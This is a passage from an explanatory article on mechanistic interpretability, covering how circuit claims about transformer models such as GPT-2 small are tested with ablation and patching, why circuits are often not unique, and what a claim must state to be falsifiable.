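# What a circuit claim in mechanistic interpretability must specify and how to test its identifiability

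## Circuits, interventions and the question of uniqueness

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers write the procedure that trains the network but not the computation it learns, so researchers have to reconstruct that computation from the network's weights and the values it produces as it runs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

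Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often report their results as circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, meaning some of its parts and the connections that carry information between them. A circuit claim says that these parts, connected in this way, produce a stated behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly. Researchers test the claim by intervening on the parts and observing the output, which is about as direct as causal evidence gets. But other circuits may pass the same test, in which case the result doesn't show which of them, if any, describes what the network does.

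### From a transformer to a graph

Nearly all of these networks are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. These vectors go through a stack of layers. The model then converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

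In between, the vector at each position is a running total, the residual stream. A component of the model takes the current total as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the vector at the end is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{\ell,h} + m_{\ell}\Big)$$

where $x_0$ is the initial vector, $a_{\ell,h}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$ added, and $m_\ell$ is what that layer's MLP block added. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. Whatever a component adds stays in the total until a later component cancels it.

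Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight (or "attention") its position gets. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors, which carry the information to be moved, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at its own position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block applies the same nonlinear function to the stream at each position separately.

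Every component's input is a sum that includes the output of each earlier component. The computational graph has a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes this graph for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A head receives edges from the input and from everything in earlier layers. An MLP block receives those and also edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output node receives edges from every other node. The graph has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. A circuit is a subset of these edges, and the number of possible subsets has nearly 10,000 digits.

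An edge in the full graph means only that information could pass between two nodes. Heads work in small subspaces of the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues note that they can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. A claim that an edge belongs to a circuit therefore goes beyond what the architecture guarantees. Nodes are usually heads and MLP blocks, but they can also be single neurons or features, which are activation patterns that represent concepts.

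### Indirect object identification

The standard example in this literature comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who set out to explain how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI. Their main measure of success was the logit difference, which for this sentence is

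$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

A positive value means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The average was 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the value was positive for 99.3% of them. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$).

Logits are convenient here because effects on them roughly add up. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and shrink them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) also recommends the logit difference, in part because it can detect components that work against the right answer, such as those found in the IOI circuit.

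A model can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and reported a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out roughly this procedure. They sorted the heads into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Reported role in the example sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
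| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, from what the Previous Token Heads recorded |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up the signal and turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
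| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Do the same with the opposite sign, which lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the Name Mover Heads are out of action |

This claim is as much about connections as about parts. In this account, for instance, the S-Inhibition Heads have almost no direct effect on the answer, but they matter because their output enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads.

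The account has gaps, several of which "Interpretability in the Wild" lists. It covers only attention heads, although the model cannot do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer. It does not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do. GPT-2 small was also already tiny by the standards of 2022. Still, IOI has become the most widely used task in circuit research, so most later disputes about what a circuit claim means have involved it.

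### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over many inputs, and the choice of value can change the result. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. They had expected the circuit to break, and this result led them to discover the Backup Name Mover Heads.

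Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. It takes three runs: one on the first input to store the component's output, one on the second input for comparison, and another on the second input with the stored output inserted. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, so that Mary was the giver, and inserted them into runs on the original sentences. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The input text was unchanged, but the model now scored "John" above "Mary" by nearly as much as it had scored "Mary" above "John".

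The direction of a patch affects what it can show. Inserting outputs from a corrupted input into a normal run, as in this experiment, tests whether the model needs the original outputs to keep its behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast this with patching from a normal run into a corrupted one, which tests whether the original outputs are enough to restore the behaviour.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. When Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside their 26-head circuit, the average logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. They counted this as evidence for the circuit.

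### "The" circuit

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that papers habitually refer to "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit", as if there were only one of each. There was already reason to doubt this for the IOI circuit in 2022, when Wang and colleagues compared the circuit they were proposing with a smaller one of 13 heads. The smaller circuit left out the backup and negative groups and had fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the proposed circuit, so the smaller circuit is better if faithfulness is the only criterion.

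They preferred the larger circuit because of a further test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same heads are knocked out of both. The larger circuit did better when the knocked-out heads were random or made up a whole group. When the researchers searched for the most damaging sets of heads, both circuits failed by similar margins.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available observations, together with one's assumptions, can determine it. Suppose a café prints only totals on its receipts, and one coffee and one cake come to 7 euros. The coffee might cost 3 euros or 4, and more receipts for the same order would not narrow this down. The sum of the two prices is therefore identifiable from these receipts, but the price of a coffee is not. Adding one receipt for two coffees and one cake would determine both prices. Knowing that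 the cake costs 4 euros would also determine them, but the answer would then depend on that information being correct.

Testing on more sentences makes a faithfulness score more precise but does not help distinguish two circuits that both reproduce the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Setting $B$ to 0 ablates it and leaves the output equal to $X$, so the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. By the same reasoning, so is {B}, and {A, B} is trivially faithful because nothing is ablated.

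Intervening on each node separately distinguishes the candidate circuits here. If we set $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B}, which excludes $A$, predicts 0. The same intervention on $B$ eliminates {A}, leaving {A, B}. Choosing the smallest circuit that works would instead eliminate {A, B}, the only candidate that includes both of the network's routes. It would also leave a tie between {A} and {B} that no even-handed preference could break, because the two nodes are interchangeable. The interventions work because we already know where the two routes are. In a large network, most of the difficulty is finding interventions that would separate the candidates.

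Trained language models show the same ambiguity. Chen and colleagues found two subgraphs of GPT-2 that both solve IOI with 100% accuracy but share 4.1% of their edges. Accuracy is a laxer standard than matching the logit difference, since the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. They argue that the two subgraphs coexist when the model runs normally, so the ambiguity is not explained by backup heads, which become important after an ablation.

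Circuits made of individual neurons may not be unique either. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, patched groups of 12 neurons in small language models. In one case, this changed the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The result shows that the group affects the answer, but not that all 12 neurons are necessary. For many of the questions, two subsets of the group with no neurons in common were each enough to switch the model's preferred answer.

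A network may have many working circuits for a task but only one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for a simple copying task from five models and found that circuits with different edges could largely replace one another. They interpret these circuits as interchangeable descriptions of one computation, from which the search algorithm picks at random. Chen and colleagues instead favour the view that several partly redundant mechanisms compete inside the model. Under either interpretation, finding one circuit that works is not enough to identify the mechanism.

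Different explanations of a network can both be right, as when one describes attention heads and the other describes neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore call explanations "incompatible" only if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but posit different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. In networks small enough to check every candidate, they found that multiple incompatible explanations met the field's own criteria.

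How much uniqueness matters depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants to predict or steer a model can use any circuit that lets them do so, and Méloux and colleagues allow that this may be a reasonable standard. Explaining how the model does the task requires evidence that singles out one circuit. Removing an ability by cutting out its circuit requires this too, because a second route may survive the cut. When several candidates fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, which in the two-node example means saying that either route would suffice.

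## Joint influence on an output versus coordinated information flow

The word "circuit" is used for at least six different claims, so two researchers can each report a circuit for the same behaviour and mean different things. One may have found a group of attention heads whose removal makes the model's answers worse, while the other may have traced a value from one head to another and shown that the receiving head uses it.

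| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-activity | The components are active on the same inputs | Recordings of activations, with no intervention |
| Joint influence | Changing the components together changes the output | Ablating or patching the group, and doing the same to comparable groups |
| Information flow | One component computes a value that another reads and uses | Changing that value only where the other component reads it |
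| Persistence | The same arrangement operates across a stated range of inputs | Separate tests on different kinds of input, not just an average |
| Algorithm | The arrangement carries out a named procedure | Interventions whose results match the procedure's predictions at each step |
| Uniqueness | No other arrangement fits as well | A search for rivals, or an argument that rules them out |

The claims generally get stronger down the table, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. For example, the Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit do little until the main Name Mover Heads are knocked out, so a group can have joint influence without being active together. One can also ask about uniqueness at any level, such as whether only one group of five heads has a given effect.

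*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to distinguish co-activity from joint influence. Observing a network establishes associations between its components and its behaviour. Ablation and patching support claims about how those edits change a metric, usually averaged over many prompts. A third kind of claim concerns what the model would have done on a particular prompt under an intervention that nobody ran. The paper argues that these claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

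### Parallel and serial networks

Joint influence does not establish information flow, even in a network with two components. Network P computes two copies of its input in parallel and adds them. Network S computes them in series:

$$\text{P:}\quad A = x,\quad B = x,\quad y = A + B$$

$$\text{S:}\quad A = x,\quad B = A,\quad y = A + B$$

$B$ takes $A$ as an input only in S. Recording activations cannot reveal this difference, because $A$, $B$ and $y$ take the same values in both networks on every input. Zeroing both $A$ and $B$ doesn't reveal it either, since this gives 0 in both networks.

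Now set $x = 1$, so that both networks output 2. Zeroing $A$ alone leaves $B$ unchanged in P, so the output is 1. In S, it also removes $B$'s input, so the output is 0. A more direct experiment changes only the value that $B$ receives from $A$, replacing it with the value $A$ has at $x = 0$. In S, $B$ becomes 0 while $A$ still contributes 1 to the sum, so the output falls to 1. P has no connection from $A$ to $B$, so its output stays at 2. In a transformer, researchers call this kind of intervention path patching.

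Zeroing $A$ alone was enough to separate P from S, but it would not be enough in general. Consider a third network, M, whose input is always 0 or 1:

$$\text{M:}\quad A = x,\quad B = x,\quad y = A + A \times B$$

M has the same activations as S on both inputs, and it gives the same output as S whichever components we zero. But in M, $B$ takes no input from $A$. Zeroing $A$ eliminates $B$'s contribution only because the output multiplies the two.

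| Intervention at $x = 1$ | P | S | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Zero $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero $A$ only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero $B$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed $B$ alone the value of $A$ at $x = 0$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If ablating one head makes another head's contribution disappear, the second head may be reading the first head's output, or some later component may depend on both. Even zeroing heads in every possible combination could fail to distinguish these two cases.

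The induction circuit, Barez and colleagues' worked case, illustrates a claim about information flow in a real model. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the model should continue with C. At the position of C, an attention head in an early layer stores the information that the previous token was B. At the second B, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record, which is C's, and raises C's score. Ablating either head should hurt the copying. The account also requires the later head to use the earlier head's record to locate C, and testing this means changing the record in the later head's input.

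Persistence is easy to overlook because most discovery methods average their scores over all the examples of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that this can merge several mechanisms into one apparent circuit, and proposes grouping the examples first. In one case, using Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found on arithmetic problems with three numbers also worked on problems with two, but the circuit found on problems with two numbers worked only on those. Averaging over both kinds of problem would have hidden this difference.

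### Definitions in use

The term "circuit" comes from work by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In* (2020), they defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network made up of features and the weighted edges between them. They put much of their effort into studying the weights. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves at a particular angle. Positive weights, laid out in the shape of the curve, connect each of these neurons to earlier, cruder curve detectors at the same angle, while detectors for the opposite angle inhibit it. Olah and colleagues could read a procedure for detecting curves from these weights. They then set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

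Under this definition, a circuit claim is mainly about the connections. Olah and colleagues also regarded circuits as falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights. The definition does not mention a task or a score, and a circuit was a piece of the network that one could study for its own sake.

Work on transformers added the task to the definition of a circuit. Wang and colleagues looked for a subgraph that was both understandable to humans and responsible for completing the IOI task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) defines a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task, where a task consists of inputs, expected outputs and a metric. This definition adds minimality and drops the requirement that humans can understand the subgraph.

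Barez and colleagues define a circuit to include the connections that carry information. They distinguish it from a mechanism, which is whatever organisation of activations and transformations produces the behaviour. A circuit is one way to describe a mechanism. They report that, in searches for the circuits behind a capability, a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a dataset. This criterion is weaker than their definition, because a circuit can recover the performance even if some of its edges don't carry the information the researcher supposes.

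Bayat Makou and colleagues drop the stronger reading. They use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They accept that what counts as a circuit then depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures faithfulness.

Even with an operational definition, it matters whether a test concerns components or connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare two ways of scoring the same circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. A proposed circuit for network S might wrongly omit the edge from $A$ to $B$ but include the edge from $A$ to the output. Source-level evaluation would restore the missing edge, and the circuit would score perfectly. Edge-level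 evaluation would leave it out, and at $x = 1$ the output would be 1 instead of 2. In the language models they tested, source-level evaluation raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. They also found that most circuit studies keep all the connections of the selected components.

Chen and colleagues apply a stricter standard, calling a subgraph a "sheaf" only if it affects the behaviour and can also perform the task by itself. The usual tests fill the rest of the model with activations from a corrupted input, and these activations can still carry much of the original information. A sheaf must work with everything outside it set to zero. Passing this test shows that the subgraph can do the task in isolation, but not that the full model does it that way.

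### Clustering heads and then removing them

Co-activity is much cheaper to measure than influence, which makes it tempting to look for circuits by grouping components that are active together. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested how far this can go. A cluster of co-active heads is compatible with three different situations:

- The heads carry out a function together, and removing them damages it.
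- The heads respond to a shared input or some other common driver, but contribute little to the output or duplicate what others do.
- The heads all add a similar bias that the rest of the network compensates for, so removing them might even help.

Xu ran 2,000 text sequences through each model. For every sequence and head, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that the head gave to any one position, and counted the head as "on" if this was above the head's own median. Every head was therefore on for half of the sequences, and heads could differ only in which sequences those were. Xu then used an Ising model, a model from statistical physics, to estimate how strongly each pair of heads was linked after accounting for the states of all the other heads, and a clustering algorithm to divide the heads into strongly linked groups.

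The clustering used no information about what the heads do. However, Xu used labels from an earlier method, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), to choose the number of clusters and which cluster to test. These labels classify heads by where they attend, such as the first token or the previous one.

In the next step, the closure test, Xu sets the outputs of all the heads in the chosen cluster to zero and does the same for five random sets of equally many heads. Xu then compares the effects on the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token, so higher is worse), the accuracy, and the logit of the correct token. For a cluster to pass, zeroing it must worsen all three measures, and the effect on at least one must stand out from the effects of zeroing the random sets.

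Xu studied two ordinary "dense" transformers, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, and a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B, in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks (here 64) and a router selects a few of them for each token. The inputs were natural text and synthetic sequences that require copying an earlier token.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random sets | Change in correct token's logit |
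| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 in one layer | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 across seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 across two layers | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 across four layers | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, inputs used to find the cluster | 22 across eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
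| OLMoE, other natural text | The same 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

All four clusters in the dense models passed. OLMo 1B on natural text gave the clearest result. Its accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%, and the increase in loss was 36 standard deviations above that for the random sets. Xu warns against reading too much into the 36, because the standard deviation is tiny when the five random sets happen to give such similar results. On the synthetic text, removing five heads from OLMo's first layer did slightly more damage than removing all 16, but the model could barely do this task even with its heads intact. It got 20 of 2,000 sequences right (1%), and this fell to 5.

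Xu calls the Pythia result on synthetic text a weak pass and considers the cluster too diffuse to be a circuit in the standard sense. Yet the cluster meets Xu's stated definition of a circuit, which is a group whose removal degrades the relevant behaviour. Xu seems to expect a circuit to have some structure that the closure test does not measure.

In the mixture-of-experts model, clustering on all the natural text produced groups that matched the labels no better than chance. Xu suspected that the heads' activity depended on the routing, so Xu divided the inputs into four sets by routing pattern and clustered the heads within each. In one set, the clusters matched the labels well, with an agreement score 3.05 standard deviations above the average from ten random divisions of the same inputs. This score does not measure the effect of removing the heads. Removing the best cluster lowered the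 loss, and lowered it more on the other inputs than on those where the cluster had appeared. Xu concludes that these heads mostly add noise.

That conclusion fits the other inputs, where accuracy and the correct token's logit also rose slightly, but it is less certain for the inputs that produced the cluster. On those inputs, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52. This counts as damage under Xu's own criteria, though Xu describes it in the discussion as a change in the wrong direction. Accuracy hardly differed from the random sets, so only the loss is evidence against the heads being useful on those inputs.

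The two measures can disagree because the loss depends on every logit, not only the correct one:

$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_{\text{correct}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$. If every logit drops by 3, the probabilities and the loss stay the same. In Pythia on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The competing tokens therefore lost nearly as much as the correct one. Xu attributes the small change in loss to later components that partly rebuild the missing output. A general drop in the logits would explain most of it without any rebuilding, although the fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% means something more specific also happened. Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main indicator, but the logit difference that Wang and colleagues used for IOI is safer because a general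 drop cancels out.

Five random sets are also very few, since a cluster with nothing special about it would still do more damage than all five about one time in six. Xu tested each cluster on the same sequences used to find it. In the natural-text tests, the random heads could come from any layer, while the dense models' clusters lay in the first few layers.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used stronger controls on GPT-2 small. Huang ablated every head separately on a copying task, picked the five with the largest effects on half of the examples, and evaluated them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the chosen five. Huang also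 tested whether the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The first run gave weak evidence that they did ($p = 0.078$), and a larger run gave even weaker evidence ($p = 0.274$). So the heads clearly influence the output, but Huang does not claim that they compute the copying.

Even with better controls, Xu's test would only test joint influence, because it removes all the heads in a cluster at once. This is the experiment that gives 0 in both P and S. Information cannot flow between the five heads in the most compact cluster, because they are all in OLMo's first layer and heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports an even clearer case, in which removing four first-layer heads from a small model cut its accuracy at recalling a code word from about 96% to about 20%, while removing four other heads from that layer changed nothing.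 This is good evidence that the first four heads jointly influence the output, but they cannot pass information to one another either.

### Attention patterns and function during training

Xu also applied the closure test to earlier training checkpoints of the three models, examining how heads that had a clear attention pattern at the end of training behaved near the beginning. Researchers often infer a head's function from its attention pattern, so one might expect the two to appear together.

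In OLMo 1B, one group of heads ends up attending strongly to the first token. After 2 billion tokens of training, this pattern had not yet appeared. The heads' preference for the first token was 0.6 times the baseline, far below Xu's threshold of 30 for a clear pattern. Removing them still reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads. Pythia 1B gave a similar result at about the same point in training. In contrast, another group of heads in Pythia already attended to the previous token at 74 times the baseline after 1 billion tokens, but removing them improved the loss and did not reduce accuracy.

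An attention pattern is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an effect on the output. Xu describes the OLMo case as function appearing before form, which may go too far. The ablation shows that the heads were useful at that stage, but they might have been doing something different from what they did at the end.

A similar caution applies to Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) ranks its 324 heads by how well their attention recovers known regulatory relationships between genes. The top-ranked heads mattered less than random heads for predicting the effects of genetic perturbations, although they had seemed the most likely place to find the model's knowledge of gene regulation. The difference was small, since removing 20 random heads lowered the score only from roughly 0.704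 to 0.697, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

### How strong a claim the word should carry

The best argument for the weak, operational use of "circuit" is that researchers can apply it. It comes with a score that lets them compare and automate search methods, and it doesn't commit them to a mechanism the data cannot support. Under a strict standard, very few subgraphs might qualify as circuits. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. For practical uses such as steering a model, a subgraph that recovers the performance may be enough.

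People who adopt the weak definition often draw the strong conclusion. For example, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* argues that because a faithfulness test corrupts most of the model, it guarantees that circuits capture a small set of task-relevant mechanisms. Passing the test guarantees only that the remaining parts can produce the behaviour under those conditions.

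Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, see this as a general habit. They count "circuit" among the field's causal terms and argue that a validation score cannot replace the assumptions needed to infer a causal claim from it. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a parallel route that is normally inactive. Of ten prominent papers they examined, five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the score from these assumptions, and three made the distinction only in part. They chose the ten deliberately, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. A follow-up on 30 papers relied on abstracts and basic publication details, so it is weak evidence of what the full papers disclose.

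On balance, the case is stronger for reserving the word "circuit" for components shown to pass information to one another. Nearly every definition describes a circuit as a graph with edges, and testing only a set of components gives no evidence about those edges. Xu could instead report that five heads in OLMo's first layer jointly influence its predictions, without weakening the finding. Requiring a circuit to be unique as well would be too strict, because a model may contain several working routes, each of which is a circuit.

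## What a circuit claim has to state

Suppose someone claims that GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences with a circuit of attention heads that finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other one. They haven't specified which experimental results would count against the claim. A defender could accept that the heads fail on a sentence with three names, or that they recover 60% of the logit difference instead of 87%, and still keep the claim.

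Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind one behaviour. It took a third paper to show that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

### Estimand, intervention class and equivalence class

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from causal inference to describe what a claim must specify. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it perfectly, such as the average change in the logit difference when we replace the output of head 9.6, one of the three Name Mover Heads, with its output on another sentence. The intervention class is the set of manipulations available for estimating that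 quantity. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that we cannot distinguish using these manipulations. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class but different values for different classes.

The network with two copying nodes, $A$ and $B$, shows how the three depend on each other. Under faithfulness tests alone, {A}, {B} and {A, B} form one equivalence class. Each of these circuits implies that at least one route carries the input to the output, so the tests identify that fact but not the number of routes. Allowing a separate intervention on each node splits the class. The network is the same in both cases, so the question of whether its circuit is identifiable is well defined only once the available interventions are specified.

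### What becomes ambiguous without each entry

A claim has to specify the behaviour and the inputs on which it occurs. For indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and the person named twice was always the giver. Small changes to such prompts can change the task. Joshi and colleagues illustrate IOI with "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", which a model could complete by repeating the word after the first "to". That shortcut fails on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", because the word after the first "to" is "the". A circuit for one of these prompts need not be a circuit for the other, although both are called IOI.

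The choice of components determines what a test removes. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, a node is a head at a particular token position. Their circuit contains 1.1% of these head-position pairs, but it includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. They left the MLP blocks, normalisation layers and embeddings intact in all their experiments. If someone took "everything outside the circuit" to include the MLP blocks and ablated them too, the circuit would fail.

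A list of heads also leaves the connections (edges) unspecified, and two circuits can look similar or unrelated depending on whether one compares heads or connections, and even on how one breaks ties between heads. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logic proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary version with those from a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. For the ten attention heads with the most connections, the average overlap was 0.666, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). But many heads had tied scores, and they had always selected tied heads in numerical order. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected from a random baseline.

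The output metric matters just as much. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. This figure is probably lower than 99.3% because the right name has to score above every other token, not just the other name, though the prompts may also differ. A circuit could preserve the 99.3% and lose much of the 49%, for instance if the logits of both names fell together.

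A claim should also list the permitted interventions and the values they insert, because a replacement value can carry information. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that mention three unrelated names. This average preserves the sentence's grammar but not the repetition of a name. An average over IOI sentences would have preserved the repetition too, because every IOI sentence repeats a name, and would have given the circuit part of the answer. The 87% faithfulness score was therefore measured with the averages supplying the sentence structure to the circuit.

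Whether 87% is a success depends on the threshold, and a threshold chosen afterwards can make almost anything a success. The choice of baseline can matter more than the number. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option, which made the models much more likely to choose that option. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the expert's choice also influences the computation when a model explains its answer. In one model, a direction in activation space tracked the expert's choice closely ($R^2 = 0.95$), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. However, a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the same effect. The result passes if the standard is to beat a random direction, but most of the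 effect does not depend on what the direction is supposed to represent.

Eftekharizadeh recommends fixing the method, the controls and the decision rule before looking at the test data, and then running the test once. A failed test supports only the verdict "not established", because the information could travel by a route that the intervention missed. Even a sensible threshold can affect the conclusion. Sheng and Fu ranked three training histories by circuit size, and the ranking changed when they raised the allowed loss for a pruned circuit from 0.04 to 0.08.

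A circuit claim must separately state the range of prompts, models and training runs over which the circuit should persist. An average over 15 templates can hide failures on several of them, and success on all 15 does not show that the circuit exists in other models or in the same model trained from another random start. Without a stated range, people can disagree about whether a failure refutes the claim or only shows where it stops applying.

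Then there is the choice between "a circuit" and "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues write it as the difference between existence and uniqueness:

$$\exists S:\ p\big(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S)\big) \neq p(y) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \exists!\,S \ \text{ up to } \sim$$

The left side means that, for some set of components $S$, replacing the activations $h_S$ with $\tilde h_S$ changes the distribution of outputs $y$. The right side means that there is exactly one such set, apart from differences that the stated equivalence $\sim$ ignores. Patching establishes only the left side. "No smaller circuit works" is a further claim, and checking it takes much more computation because it covers every smaller circuit.

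Some uses of a circuit do not require it to be unique, but even a modest claim should describe the equivalence class of circuits that would have passed the same tests. For IOI, this class includes the 13-head circuit, which did better than the 26-head one on faithfulness alone.

Lan and colleagues automated part of this by having a language model check a written explanation against ten guidelines. A toy explanation of IOI met eight of them. It did not cover other random seeds or how the pruning procedure broke ties. Those omissions are useful to catch, but none of the guidelines requires the author to name a metric, a threshold or the edges, so an explanation could meet all ten and still be hard to refute.

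### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The form of the question limits which claims the answer can support. Pearl's causal hierarchy has three levels, and Joshi and colleagues stress that evidence at one level does not justify claims at a higher one. Each level supports a different kind of claim about head 9.6.

| Level | Example of a finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
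| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | The head attends to "Mary" when the model answers "Mary" | Its attention predicts the answer | Whether the model uses the head's output |
| Intervention | Replacing the head's output lowers the average logit difference | Changing this head changes IOI behaviour under the tested conditions | Whether other routes exist, and whether the effect holds on other prompts |
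| Counterfactual | On this sentence, the model would have answered "John" if the head's output had been different | A causal statement about one run | Whether the same is true of other sentences |

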